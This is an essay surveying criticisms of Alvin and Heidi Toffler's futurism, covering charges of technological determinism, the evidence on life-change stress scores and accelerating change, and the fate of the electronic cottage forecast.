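# Criticisms of Alvin Toffler: technological determinism and pop futurism

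## What Toffler argued and why it drew critics

Alvin Toffler (1928–2016) was an American journalist who became one of the most widely read writers on the future in the twentieth century. He and his wife Heidi (1929–2019) produced several bestsellers, chiefly *Future Shock* (1970), *The Third Wave* (1980) and *Powershift* (1990), about how computers, jet travel, the contraceptive pill and other recent developments were changing work, family life and politics. He made his name by arguing that change is accelerating and that people can cope with only so much of it.

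Some critics call Toffler a technological determinist, someone who thinks technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. Others think his evidence was thin or his psychological claims were wrong. Still others dismiss his books as pop futurism, meaning writing about the future that is aimed at a mass or business audience and has no testable method. Several of these critics still admire him. The books' argument is more connected than their reputation for gadgets and catchphrases suggests, and most of the criticisms make sense only as objections to a particular step in it.

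### The Tofflers

Alvin and Heidi Toffler began on the far left. After New York University they moved to Cleveland and spent about five years of the 1950s working in factories and organising workers; Heidi became a shop steward in an aluminium foundry. A long 1995 profile in The New Republic concluded that Alvin had either belonged to the Communist Party or worked very closely with it, though he dodged the question and asked whether the interviewer was from the FBI. The Tofflers dropped Marxism because it predicted that workers would get poorer, and the workers around them were not. Alvin said he kept one Marxist conviction, that history is more than a series of episodes and can be modelled.

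Toffler then worked as a journalist, first for a union-backed newspaper, then in Washington, and then at the business magazine *Fortune*, where he became labour columnist in 1959. After leaving in 1962, he wrote studies for IBM, Xerox and AT&T, and advised AT&T's managers to break up their company more than a decade before the US government forced them to. According to a biographical entry from EBSCO, a reference publisher, this consulting introduced him to leading scientists and helped his research for *Future Shock*.

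Criticism of "Toffler" usually concerns the work of two people, Alvin and Heidi Toffler, although Heidi's name did not appear on the covers until the 1990s. Alvin told *The New Republic* that all the books had been joint work, and he had said much the same in the acknowledgements to *Future Shock*: "It is, in large measure, her book as well as mine."

### Where the phrase came from

In the summer of 1965, Alvin Toffler published "The Future as a Way of Life" in the glossy magazine *Horizon*. The article described "future shock", a phrase he modelled on culture shock, the bewilderment travellers feel when familiar cues no longer work. Travellers can go home, he argued, but people whose own country has changed around them cannot, and he asked readers to imagine this happening to an entire society at once. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) reproduces the passage, which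 also appears almost word for word in the first chapter of *Future Shock*. The article led to a $15,000 contract from Random House, and Toffler spent the next five years visiting universities and laboratories and interviewing, by his account, hundreds of experts.

Toffler wrote that he had coined the phrase "future shock". Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, is less sure, and points to a 1963 talk in which the American education writers Neil Postman and Charles Weingartner used it for "social paralysis induced by rapid technological change". The claim comes from Postman, who later recalled an address to the National Council of Teachers of English around the middle of that year and believed that he and Weingartner had been the first to use the phrase in public. His recollection is reasonable evidence that the phrase was in use before 1965, but not that Toffler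 took it from him, since anyone who knew the term "culture shock" could have come up with it independently.

The two definitions differ in a way that is relevant to later disputes. Postman and Weingartner included technology in theirs, while Toffler's mentions only "too much change in too short a time", so he needed a separate argument to bring technology in.

### The argument of *Future Shock*

In *Future Shock*, Toffler argues that technology speeds up change, which fills everyday life with temporary and unfamiliar things and too many choices. He says people can adapt to only so much of this, and that the richest countries are pushing past the limit. Beyond it, he argues, individuals fall ill or behave irrationally, and so do the institutions they run.

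Toffler calls technology "that great, growling engine of change" but adds that it is not the only one, since shifts in climate or fertility can also upset a society. He thinks technology is different because it feeds on itself. Someone has an idea, someone else puts it to use, and as the use spreads, it gives other people new ideas. Toffler held that the gaps between these stages were all shrinking. New machines can also be combined with old ones, and the possible combinations multiply far faster than the machines do. Ten machines allow about a thousand groupings and twenty allow about a million, though most are no doubt useless. He describes knowledge as the engine's fuel, which the computer had just made much richer. He named the result the accelerative thrust and, in Slaughter's (2001) summary, regarded it as a new force in history.

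Toffler's best-known illustration of accelerating change divides the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about sixty-two years each. People spent 650 of them in caves. Large numbers of people saw a printed word only in the last six, and most goods in daily use date from the 800th.

Toffler argued that change was speeding up and that its rate has effects of its own, whatever the change is and wherever it leads. He thought even welcome changes therefore have drawbacks. The sociologist William Ogburn had already written about "cultural lag", the strain that appears when one part of society changes faster than another. Toffler focused instead on the gap between how fast a person's surroundings change and how fast that person can respond.

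Toffler links society to the individual by dividing experience into "situations", each made up of things, a place, people, an organisation and ideas, and each lasting a certain time. Acceleration shortens situations, so people go through more of them each year and replace their things, homes, jobs, friends and ideas more quickly. He calls the rate of this turnover "transience" and compares it to a grocer's stock, where milk moves faster than tinned asparagus. His opening example is Barbie. In the 1960s, the toymaker Mattel let girls trade in an old doll for an improved one, whereas their mothers had kept one doll until it fell apart. Toffler thought the trade-in taught girls not to get attached.

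Transience comes with two other pressures, novelty and diversity. Novelty is the share of situations for which past experience is no guide. Diversity is the growing number of options, in products and in whole ways of living, up to the point Toffler calls overchoice. A fast pace requires people to decide quickly, but unfamiliar situations take longer to judge, and every extra option adds information to consider. Toffler claims that modern life keeps replacing decisions that take no thought, such as boarding the 8:05 train to work, with harder ones, such as whether to take a job at another firm.

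Toffler uses the term "adaptive range" for the amount of change that a person or a society can absorb before breaking down. The range has a lower limit as well as an upper one, because too little stimulation also impairs people, as researchers had found with men at isolated Antarctic posts. He explains the upper limit with a worker on an assembly line for children's blocks, who has to press a button whenever a red block goes by. The worker makes hardly any mistakes at a moderate speed, but his mind wanders when the belt is very slow, and when it is too fast he misses blocks, gets flustered and eventually gives up. If he instead has to watch for a sequence, such as yellow, red, red, green, and choose among several buttons, speeding up the belt ruins his accuracy even sooner.

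Toffler argued that the body has limits of the same kind. Anything new sets off what psychologists call the orientation response, in which the pupils widen, the heart rate changes and the nerves release a little adrenalin. Longer strain also triggers a hormonal response. He reasoned that each reaction is useful but causes some wear, so a society that keeps multiplying novelties wears its members out. He formally defined future shock as the physical and mental distress that follows when change overloads these bodily systems and the person's ability to make decisions. For evidence he relied on the life-change score, which psychiatrists used to predict illness by adding up points for events such as bereavement, divorce or moving house.

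The symptoms range from anxiety and irritability to apathy, and Toffler sorted the sufferers into types. The Denier insists that nothing has really changed. The Specialist keeps up with his own field and ignores the rest. The Reversionist clings to routines that used to work, and Toffler found this type both among supporters of George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, and in hippie communes. The Super-Simplifier seizes on one idea that explains everything. Under this scheme, doubting that change is accelerating looks like a symptom, which helps shield the theory from criticism. Toffler also extended the diagnosis to the whole country, treating drug use, mysticism, vandalism and "the sick apathy of millions" as signs of a future-shocked society. He thought governments had their own form of the illness, in which events moved faster than officials could make decisions.

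Toffler asked readers to imagine a "probably" before every "will" and admitted to using anecdotes and expert opinion where he lacked hard data. He compared himself to the medieval mapmakers whose inaccurate maps still helped explorers reach the New World. Kirkus Reviews (1970) called the book "soft" futurology, meaning it dealt with the human side of technical progress.

### Anticipatory democracy

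Toffler thought that any attempt to suppress change would fail and that many changes were overdue. He suggested that individuals could protect themselves by keeping "stability zones", such as an old car or a long-held job, while the rest of their lives changed. For society, he proposed measures including an agency that could assess a major invention before its release and, if necessary, go to court to delay it.

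Toffler's largest proposal was anticipatory democracy, which would combine long-range forecasting with wide public participation in choosing the goals of change. He argued that the planners of the day, in capitalist and communist countries alike, cared too much about economics, looked only a year or two ahead and gave orders from the top. He considered such orders undemocratic and also impractical, because in a fast and complicated society people at the top cannot find out quickly enough what effects their plans are having. Under his proposal, experts would estimate which futures are probable, artists and other imaginative people would add to the list of possible ones, and the public would say which it preferred.

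The public would do so in "social future assemblies", which would meet for short periods with a changing membership, like juries. Technical staff would work out what each goal would cost. The assemblies would advise elected representatives without binding them, and people at home could take part through televised games. Toffler had a precedent for these games. In the spring of 1969, 50,000 high-school students in three American cities followed a simulated war in the Congo on television and phoned in advice to the players.

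Few readers remember any of this. A retrospective on the website Resilience compares the book to a three-act Hollywood film whose audience remembers the danger but almost nothing of the escape. Hines (2015), in *Future Shock revisited*, also finds more diagnosis than prescription in the book, and notes its language of alarm, of which his favourite example is "hammerblows". Toffler himself wrote in the closing pages that the book's basic thrust was diagnosis.

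### From the speed of change to its direction

Ten years later, Toffler (1980) wrote in *The Third Wave* that he was turning from the processes of change, the subject of *Future Shock*, to its directions. He acknowledged that the earlier book had offered no systematic picture of the society to come.

Toffler divides history into three waves of change. The First Wave was farming, which began about ten thousand years ago and took thousands of years to spread. Families worked together at home and produced mostly for their own use. The Second Wave was industry, which took about three hundred years. It moved work into factories and cities, shifted production towards exchange, and brought standard products, fixed hours and central control, under Soviet socialism as much as under capitalism. The Third Wave is the computer and information civilisation that Toffler saw arriving in his own time and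 expected to be complete within a few decades. In it, firms make a greater variety of goods, many people work from an "electronic cottage" linked to others by computer, families take many forms, and nation-states lose powers to international bodies and to their own regions.

Toffler used the waves to connect events. He said the break-up of the nuclear family, the energy crisis, cults, cable television, flexible working hours and separatism in Quebec and Corsica were all parts of one event, the death of industrialism. Toffler was a former Marxist, and his taste for a model of history shows here, though the main struggle he describes is between waves and cuts across classes. He told The New Republic that the Third Wave side would include "everybody from Bill Gates to a receptionist at Microsoft".

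*Future Shock* (1970) had also stressed the harm that change does to people. *The Third Wave* (1980) gave equal weight to the harm of changing too slowly, and Toffler's tone shifted from alarm to hope. Change still accelerates in the later book, since each wave is far shorter than the one before it. But the argument no longer depends on limits to how much change people can handle, so a reader could reject all of the psychology in *Future Shock* and still accept *The Third Wave*.

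In *Powershift* (1990), the last book of the trilogy, Toffler argued that knowledge was overtaking wealth and force as the main source of power. He described the state as the last stronghold of the Second Wave and warned that religious extremists, anti-technological greens and xenophobes could together bring on a new dark age.

### Where the critics aim

Critics who accuse Toffler of technological determinism dispute his premise that technology drives social change, and their objection also applies to his account of the waves. The New Republic's profile makes the accusation against *Future Shock* while praising much else in the book. Other critics doubt that change is accelerating, and Resilience questions the growth figures behind that claim. Hines disputes the adaptive range because he thinks people have proved more adaptable than Toffler forecast. Gioia goes further and holds that the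 opposite of future shock happened. Doubts about the life-change score bear on the claim that overload leads to illness. The complaint about pop futurism concerns how the Tofflers gathered, packaged and sold the whole argument, and whether their readers, corporate clients and political admirers helped shape it.

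## Does technology drive social change?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of technological determinism, in which technology's own logic dictates social change, from a weaker form, in which society also shapes technology but technical momentum still has the most influence.

Chandler (1995), in *Technological or Media Determinism*, writes that determinists make technology the sole or main cause of social change and treat human arrangements as secondary. One of his examples is the anthropologist Leslie White, who divided a culture into three layers, with technology at the bottom, social organisation in the middle and philosophy on top. White held that technology determines the whole. Chandler also warns that many sociologists use "determinist" as a term of abuse, so the word alone may not show what a critic is objecting to.

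The opposing view, the social shaping of technology, holds that people, institutions and interests determine which technologies get built and what those technologies do. In an image Jedlička borrows from the historian Alex Roland, a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it, and someone first had to open it by inventing the technology.

### The engine of change

The main evidence that Toffler was a technological determinist is his description of technology as a "great, growling engine of change", but he qualified the phrase again near the end of *Future Shock*. There he lists population growth, urbanisation and the shifting balance of young and old among the causes of acceleration. He calls technology "a critical node in the network of causes" and says it "may be the node that activates the entire net", which is a weak and tentative form of determinism.

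His examples lean further towards the strong form. He notes that the clock came before Newton's picture of the universe as a great clockwork, and suggests that the machine prompted the idea. He repeats the common beliefs that the car loosened family ties and that transistor radios helped to revive Arab nationalism. In each case the machine comes first and society responds, and Toffler does not ask why people wanted cars or who was broadcasting to the radios. The fact that a machine came before a social change is also weak evidence that it caused the change. Chandler thinks it is impossible to isolate one cause of a social process and prove that it is the main one.

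Another problem is that Toffler's broad definition of technology makes his premise hard to test. It covers techniques as well as machines, including ways to breed fish, count votes and teach history. This avoids equating technology with hardware, but if a new way of counting votes is a technology, many political reforms are technological changes by definition.

In explaining why innovation was speeding up, Toffler conceded more to the view that society shapes technology than his critics notice. He credited "social devices" that people had invented to hasten the process, rather than people becoming more eager or less lazy. The main one was a large research and development industry that was deliberately trying to shorten the gap between an idea and its use. By this account, companies and governments were helping to speed up technological change.

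An unsigned essay from July 1971, also titled *Future Shock*, agreed that people were under stress but argued that Toffler had blamed the wrong cause. Its author attributed much of the recent strain to rapid social, political and ideological change, as Gioia later did for the 1960s, and feared that a wrong diagnosis would lead people to slow technology down for no benefit. A technical advance need not alter daily life. Nuclear power was a great one, but someone pressing a light switch cannot tell whether the electricity came from uranium or coal. The author still credited earlier inventions such as the car with remaking the middle-class family, and did not believe in social shaping.

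### Does the model run only one way?

Zócalo Public Square's *The Muddled Legacy of Alvin Toffler* appeared shortly after his death in 2016. Its author, a scholar at Arizona State University, accepts that future shock may be real but says Toffler misunderstood its cause and so prescribed the wrong cure. The essay finds three mistakes:

- Toffler's model runs only from technology to society, whereas people decide what to conceive, design, manufacture and use.
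- He trusted predictive models too much, although prediction fails in systems where people and technology affect each other.
- His citizens' assemblies could not do their job. Citizens' values are not data that a predictive model can use, and people who think technology simply arrives will not notice the powerful people behind it.

The first point is too sweeping, because Toffler did describe societies choosing their technologies, though choosing them badly. In *The Third Wave*, he wrote that for three hundred years capitalist and socialist countries alike had asked only whether a new technology would bring economic gain or military strength. But he showed little interest in who made the choices. In *Future Shock*, he allowed only an "occasional point" to radicals who complained of a ruling class, and declared that for much technology "no one is in charge". The Zócalo essay is strongest against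 that passage, because a firm that designs and sells a product plainly has some control over technology.

Toffler's views on forecasting are closer to those in the Zócalo Public Square essay than the essay suggests. The essay uses the story of Oedipus to show how a prophecy can bring about the event it foretells. Toffler had already written in 1970 that forecasts tend to fulfil or defeat themselves, and he thought it foolish to oversell what science could predict. He also wanted "imaginetic centers" where sculptors, dancers and parking attendants would speculate about city traffic, and teams of social scientists and novelists who would work out rival utopias. These proposals are close to the plausible scenarios that the essay recommends, and both writers praise the Institute for the Future. Still, Toffler expected a lot from better forecasting. He dismissed as a "popular myth" the idea that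 the future is unknowable, and he blamed society's loss of control partly on poor images of probable futures.

The essay instead proposes "anticipatory governance", in which ordinary citizens hold two-way discussions with experts, and social scientists work inside laboratories, where they can prompt researchers to think about their choices as they make them. Toffler wanted governments to set goals for research, but his main safeguard was to screen inventions before their release, which is late in the process if people shape a technology while designing it.

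### The possible and the probable

The 1995 profile in The New Republic makes a narrower charge, that *Future Shock* confused what was technically possible with what was historically probable because Toffler ignored "the mesh of social relations in which technological change takes place". It cites his forecasts of widespread cloning and undersea colonies, which it calls "daffy technological determinism". An invention can work and still not spread, because it costs too much, the law forbids it or few people want it.

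Contrary to the profile's account, the Tofflers later abandoned this way of thinking only in part. In *The Third Wave*, Toffler still thought "aquavillages" likely, some of them wholly under water. He reasoned that sites at sea cost nothing, that the ocean would supply cheap energy and that oil rigs had already provided much of the engineering. He quoted a journal on who might want floating cities, from crowded countries to companies avoiding tax, but he based the forecast mainly on cost and technical feasibility. In a footnote he defended his earlier predictions about cloning by pointing to the discovery of recombinant DNA in 1973. He was more careful about where genetics would lead, saying it was too early to know how biotechnology would develop.

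The New Republic's profile of Toffler found a similar optimism in his hope that poor farming countries could use new technology to skip the industrial stage. By 1995 the Asian countries that had reached the Third Wave had industrialised first, and the profile saw little prospect of semiconductor factories in African countries that depended on farming and mining. Toffler acknowledged in later books that some countries might get left behind.

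### Technological utopianism

Rob Kling, a computing scholar at the University of California, Irvine, objected more to how Toffler persuaded people than to his theory of history. *Alvin Toffler and Technological Utopianism* (Kling, 1991) calls an analysis technologically utopian when the use of a particular technology is central to its vision of a good society. Someone who believes that computers would bring a good society if people chose to use them well can be a utopian in this sense without being a determinist. Kling thought *The Third Wave* had both faults, since he described its great transformations as "driven by technological change".

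He took his evidence from one chapter, "The Intelligent Environment", and counted a single paragraph in it on the possible problems of computerisation. The count is nearly right. In one paragraph Toffler asks whether machines might escape human control, whether Big Brother could listen in through the toaster and whether people's minds would waste away. In the next he responds with counter-questions, most of them reassuring. Two pages later he adds that computers break down and sometimes make dangerous errors. He worries more in the following chapter, where he expects some office workers to move "down—and eventually out".

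Kling's larger complaint is that Toffler chose only illustrations that suited an optimistic thesis. To show how information was changing, Toffler described The Source, an early online service. Kling would have added television news, which cut stories into slices of 30 to 90 seconds, and the evidence that functional illiteracy was rising in the United States. Toffler had written about both fragmented information and illiteracy, but he presented machines as the solution to each, which tends to support Kling's point. He called the computer "one antidote to blip culture" because it could assemble the fragments into meaningful wholes, and he thought talking machines might let people who cannot read do many more jobs.

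Kling saw some value in utopian writing and credited Toffler with opening important questions. But he feared that readers, especially technologists, would find the utopian picture so attractive that they would stop looking at how computerisation works out in practice. SF Encyclopedia's *Toffler, Alvin* defends him against a cruder version of this criticism, saying that people who read him as simply promoting techno-fixes underestimate the complexity of his arguments. It also describes *The Third Wave* as the more utopian book.

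### From cheap computers to dispersed power

The electronic cottage is a good test of Toffler's reasoning because he argued step by step from a machine to a redistribution of power, and because many people have since tried working from home with computers.

Toffler began with factories. At a Western Electric plant in Illinois, production workers had outnumbered office and technical staff three to one. After the plant switched to making electronic equipment, the two groups were equal in size, so half of its 2,000 employees now handled information. One manager guessed that 600 to 700 people could already work at home. An executive at a Canadian drug company estimated that 75 percent of its staff could do so if the firm supplied the equipment.

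Toffler next argued from cost, using a study of 2,048 insurance employees in Los Angeles by Jack Nilles and his team. The employees drove 12.4 million miles a year to and from work, at a cost of $2.73 million in 1974 prices. Petrol was getting more expensive and telecommunications cheaper, so Toffler concluded that "at some point the curves must cross". Nilles had assumed that staff would move to neighbourhood offices, and Toffler extended the argument to working from home.

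Toffler predicted that people who worked at home could change jobs without moving house, so they would stay in one place longer and take more part in local life. He also thought those who bought their own terminals would become something like independent entrepreneurs, with more ownership of the "means of production".

Toffler listed many objections to the electronic cottage, including the need to meet colleagues and the likely hostility of unions, and he said nobody could know whether it would become the norm. But he claimed that if even 10 to 20 percent of the workforce switched to working from home within 20 to 30 years, the economy, cities, families and politics would change "almost beyond our recognition".

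His managers were estimating how many people could work at home, not how many would. By 2010, the end of Toffler's 30 years, computers and internet connections were cheap and common in rich countries. Yet US census surveys found that only about 6 percent of workers worked mainly from home as late as 2019. The figure was about 18 percent in 2021 and about 14 percent in 2023. These surveys miss people who work at home a day or two a week, whom Toffler also expected, but they clearly show that the jump came after 2019, years after the technology had become common.

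Home working rose in the spring of 2020 because governments and employers told people to stay at home during the pandemic, not because computers had suddenly improved. The technology was still necessary, since much of that work would have stopped without it. In Roland's image, the door had been open for years, but most employers had declined to go through it. The share of home working stayed well above its old level after offices reopened, which suggests that habit and management had been holding back something many people could do well. The share also passed Toffler's threshold of 10 percent, but although working life changed for millions of people, family life and politics remained recognisable.

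The last step, from home work to dispersed power, is the weakest. The New Republic contrasts a programmer who works at home with a telemarketer who answers customers' calls at home for a large retailer. Both are products of the Third Wave and both may have a computer and a phone line, but the telemarketer's position resembles that of a textile worker paid by the piece in the early industrial revolution. Toffler considered both kinds of worker. He thought typing and data entry would be among the easiest jobs to move, but the firm he presented as a "seed of the future" was a British one with 400 part-time programmers, nearly all of whom worked from home. Differences in skill, contracts and the employer's power, rather than in equipment, explain why one home worker can bargain and another cannot.

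The profile adds that Toffler was right about individual firms, which were spinning off divisions and dispersing their operations, but wrong about the economy as a whole. Control of capital was becoming more centralised, even in the computer industry, where a few large companies increasingly dominated a field once made up of many small start-ups. Moving work into employees' homes does not necessarily reduce a company's control over them.

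### Toffler's own account of causes

Toffler answered the charge of determinism most directly in *The Third Wave*, where he wrote that the industrial revolution had "no single or dominant cause". He argued that technology by itself was not the driving force of history, and neither were ideas, economics or the class struggle. This rejects Marx's answer as well as the one his critics attribute to him. His history of the steam engine fits this view well. Britain used up its timber and turned to coal, the mines went deeper, and horse-driven pumps could no longer keep the water out. Engineers perfected the steam engine to solve that problem. Among the forces behind industrial civilisation, he gave special weight to an economic change, the growing separation of producers from consumers.

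Toffler himself attacked the kind of explanation his critics accuse him of using. Chandler calls determinism a "billiard ball model", in which one thing strikes another and moves it. Toffler used the same image to describe the industrial age's idea of cause, which he thought was on its way out. He divided a civilisation into a "techno-sphere", a "socio-sphere", an "info-sphere" and a "power-sphere", and set out to show how they affect one another. He also denied that automation determines the number of jobs. In a comparison of seven countries between 1963 and 1973, Japan invested most heavily in new technology and had the fastest growth in employment, while Britain invested least in machinery and lost the most jobs.

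Toffler also called for public control of technology, which a strong determinist would have no reason to do. Slaughter regards collective control of innovation as part of the main thrust of *Future Shock*, and thinks the closing chapters on remedies hold its best ideas. In *The Third Wave*, Toffler sided with the "techno-rebels", scientists and other citizens who wanted to choose technologies to suit the kind of society people wished for.

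But Toffler explained the future differently from the past. His chapters on the future begin with new energy sources and machines, then move to new media and computers, then to changes in production, and only after that to the family, the corporation and the nation. He told readers who wanted to restore the nuclear family to start by smashing the computer, which he thought a greater threat to it than abortion laws or the gay rights movement. He wrote that if office workers have computers at home, "they no longer need to huddle". The New Republic describes this account as a loose version of Marx's distinction between the base of society, where production happens, and everything that rests on it.

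A commentator in Elon University's collection of predictions complains that futurologists such as Toffler overemphasise technological determinism in history and then project it into the future. In *The Third Wave*, however, Toffler attributed past change to many causes and relied mainly on technology only in his forecasts. This may be because a futurist can visit laboratories and list the machines under development, but has no similar list of coming strikes, laws and epidemics.

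Toffler could have addressed questions of power in *Previews and Premises* (1983), a book-length interview with the left-wing South End Press, which planned to ask him about class, ownership and political authority. In his *Reason* review, "Spare Us These High-Tech Utopias!", Jerome Tuccille wrote that the interviewers never seriously challenged Toffler and that he mostly repeated *The Third Wave*. Tuccille was hard to please, though, since he had found that book boring too.

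Toffler denied that technology is the sole cause of change and thought people could and should steer it, so he was not a strong determinist. Weak determinism fits both books, and the forecasts best of all. Technology is the first cause he looks at, and people usually come in afterwards to adapt to it, resist it or regulate it.

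## Does the evidence show faster change and harm?

Toffler could be right that change is speeding up and making people ill, even if he exaggerated technology's part in it. He offered much evidence for both claims, but critics doubt that it supports them.

John Naughton (1980) complained in *All Change*, his Times Literary Supplement review of *The Third Wave*, that Toffler confused illustration with proof. Naughton's example comes from a passage on changing work patterns, where Toffler reports that part-timers made up an estimated 65 percent of the staff at the J. L. Hudson department stores around Detroit. Toffler adds that Prudential Insurance employed about 1,600 part-timers and that 15 to 20 percent of Swiss industrial firms had adopted flexible hours. These figures may be correct, but Toffler picked the firms himself, and one chain of stores at one time cannot show that part-time work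 was growing. Naughton thought Toffler searched the world's data only for confirmation and never used it to test a hypothesis.

Toffler had already partly answered this complaint by comparing himself to the medieval mapmakers. He wrote that nobody could have drawn better maps until someone had made a bold first attempt, and that theories "do not have to be 'right' to be enormously useful". Naughton said he might accept the method if Toffler were open about it, and Toffler was open about it in the introduction to *Future Shock*. But in the same introduction he called future shock "a real sickness", which is a stronger claim than a rough theory can support.

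Maps also improved because sailors came back with corrections, so the comparison gives readers a reason to check which of Toffler's claims held up. In *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (Resilience, 2020), the futurist Andrew Curry says Toffler filled his map with fantastical creatures, some of which nobody ever saw again. But Curry also thinks the map led Toffler to a testable claim in *The Third Wave* about the rise of the service economy.

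### Life changes and illness

Toffler relied most on the life-change score as evidence of harm. Thomas Holmes and the psychiatrist Richard Rahe devised the score in the 1960s. They listed 42 events and asked people to rate how much readjustment each would take, compared with marriage, which was given an arbitrary value of 500. Holmes and Rahe then averaged the ratings and divided them by ten, so marriage is worth 50 points and the death of a spouse 100 (Johnson and Sarason, 1978, *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*). A person's score is the total for all the events in a recent period, often a year.

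Suppose that in one year a man marries (50 points), changes to a different line of work (36), takes out a mortgage (31), moves house (20), goes on holiday (13) and celebrates Christmas (12). He scores 162 on the points listed by the textbook publisher Macmillan. A widower whose wife's death (100) changes his finances (38), social life (18) and sleep (16), and who also celebrates Christmas (12), scores 184. *How Stress Is Related to Age, Education, Physical Activity, Body Mass Index*, a study of Polish men, gives the usual reading of such totals. On that reading, both men have the same 37 percent chance of illness within two years, because both score between 150 and 199. The chance is 51 percent for scores of 200 to 299 and 79 percent for scores over 300.

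That fits Toffler's view that the amount of change matters, whatever its direction. But nothing on the list is a technology, so a new machine adds points only indirectly, for example by putting someone out of work. People also married, moved and lost relatives long before computers existed. Toffler needed separate evidence that technical change was making such events more common, which research on illness could not provide.

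The study Toffler described at greatest length began in San Diego in August 1967. Rahe and Ransom Arthur, who headed a navy research unit, asked about 3,000 men on three cruisers what had changed in their lives over the previous year. The ships then went to sea for about six months, and the researchers compared the men's answers with their medical records. The design was sound because the men reported their life changes before anyone knew who would fall ill. Toffler wrote that the 10 percent of men with the highest life-change scores had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent with the lowest.

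Rahe, Arthur and their colleague Jack Mahan published the results in 1970. The correlation between score and illness was 0.118, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the scores accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation in illness. Toffler's comparison can still be accurate, because it leaves out the four-fifths of the men whose scores fell in between, but a ship's doctor could not have used the scores to predict who would get sick. Johnson and Sarason put the usual correlation in other studies a little higher, at 0.20 to 0.30, which still accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation.

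Illness may cause some of the events, which would explain part of even this small link. Johnson and Sarason cite a critic, Hudgens, who suggested that as many as 29 of the 42 items could be symptoms or consequences of illness, such as a change in sleeping habits or trouble with the boss. Heart patients may also remember more upheavals than healthy people because they are looking for an explanation. The navy study avoided that problem, and researchers who counted only events outside a person's control still found a link. A third factor could still cause both the upheaval and the illness.

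The most damaging finding for Toffler is that welcome changes were not associated with illness. When Vinokur and Selzer scored good and bad events separately, only the bad ones were associated with depression, anxiety and similar problems. Sarason and colleagues found the same pattern for physical illness among students at the Navy Submarine School, and it was stronger in those with little support from other people. The original score cannot show this difference because it gives a change in financial state 38 points whether someone goes bankrupt or inherits a fortune. Some of the worst events also involve no practical change at first, and *Measuring Life Events and Their Association With Clinical Disorder* gives the example of betrayal in a close relationship. If mainly bad events make people ill, the direction of change matters, and Toffler's central idea about its rate loses most of its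 medical support.

A London study of 4,486 widowers found that their death rate rose by about 40 percent in the first six months after their wives died. Toffler suggested that the cause might be the many changes a widower suddenly has to make, rather than grief, but later results fit grief at least as well as they fit his explanation.

Toffler's claims about short-term arousal were better supported. In Stockholm, Lennart Levi showed a group of women office workers a different film on each of four nights and measured their stress hormones. The levels fell during a travelogue and rose during a war film that made the women angry, but they also rose during the comedy *Charley's Aunt*. Pleasant excitement can therefore trigger the same bodily reaction as distress, but this does not show that it wears people out, as Toffler's argument required.

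Toffler admitted that there was less direct evidence on the effects of too much stimulation than on those of too little. To make up for this, he cited soldiers who had collapsed in battle and tornado survivors, including a girl in Waco, Texas, who climbed through a shop's broken window and calmly bought a record. These people had been in mortal danger, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what novelty alone does. Culture shock is better evidence, since a traveller can suffer it in safety, but travellers are also cut off from their friends and often from their language.

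Rahe himself became more cautious. In *Life Change and Illness Studies* (1978), he and Arthur wrote that early work in the field had led to simplistic explanations. In the first Seattle studies, about 30 percent of the people with very high scores did not fall ill in the following year, and the two men considered what might have protected them, such as friends and ways of coping. They still thought life changes mattered. The scale remains in wide use, and *The social readjustment rating scale*, a recent update, counts more than 6,000 publications that cite it. But a rival scale of daily hassles tended to predict anxiety and depression better, according to Simply Psychology's *Social Readjustment Rating Scale (SRRS)*. Toffler did say that small events add up, but many hassles, such as the same traffic jam every morning, are routine rather than new.

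### Is change accelerating?

Toffler conceded that there is "no absolute way to measure change" and that social processes are harder to measure than physical ones. He then appealed to what he called widespread agreement among scholars. One of them, the social psychologist Warren Bennis, had said of the pace of change that "only the exaggerations appear to be true". Curry considers this appeal circular, because it treats experts saying that change is accelerating as proof that it is. That is slightly unfair, since Toffler went on to give figures, but Curry also finds serious problems with those.

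Toffler traced the growth of cities and energy use back to 1850, but for economic growth he switched to the boom after the Second World War. He compared a 5 percent rise in French industrial production between 1910 and 1939 with a rise of about 220 percent between 1948 and 1965. This comparison is especially lopsided because the first period includes a world war and the Depression, while the second began when France was still recovering from another war.

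Toffler also treated the boom as normal. He wrote that growth of 5 to 10 percent a year was "not uncommon" in the most industrialised countries, that their output was doubling about every fifteen years, and that the doubling times were shrinking, so someone born into such a society might see its output grow thirty-twofold in a lifetime. Curry says 1970 was almost the last moment when anyone could make such claims about the richer countries. Toffler put American growth at 4.5 percent a year, which would have made the economy nearly eleven times as large by 2024, but it was a little over four times as large. He also expected the world's urban population to double within eleven years, but by United Nations estimates it took more than twenty-five.

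Toffler used the speed of travel as evidence that technology was changing faster. Camel caravans averaged eight miles per hour in 6000 BC, steam trains reached 100 in the 1880s, aircraft passed 400 in 1938, and astronauts were orbiting at 18,000 by the 1960s. Curry objects that these examples aren't comparable, because merchants rode camels but only a handful of people had been in a space capsule. Toffler also mixed average speeds with top speeds, so an English mail coach of 1784 appears slower than a chariot of 1600 BC. The trend then stopped, as supersonic travel never became the norm and airliners today fly at about the speed they did when *Future Shock* came out.

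Curry's general explanation is the S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as it meets limits. He thinks Toffler mistook the steep middle of the curve for a permanent condition. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an answer to this objection from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that its successors build on it and improve faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Toffler could have said the same, since he thought each new machine could combine with all the old ones. This argument requires faster-improving successors to keep arriving, and none has arrived in passenger transport.

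The claim that change is accelerating is also much older than Toffler. Curry traces it back at least to the Romans. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based on how quickly coal output was doubling. Fisher and Severini report that he later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Loewen (2016), in *Future Shock and History*, adds that historians had long used modernisation and its discontents to explain events from the French Revolution to the rise of the Ku Klux Klan. Adams and Toffler may both have been right, and describing the same long acceleration, but it was not the "totally new social force" that Toffler called it.

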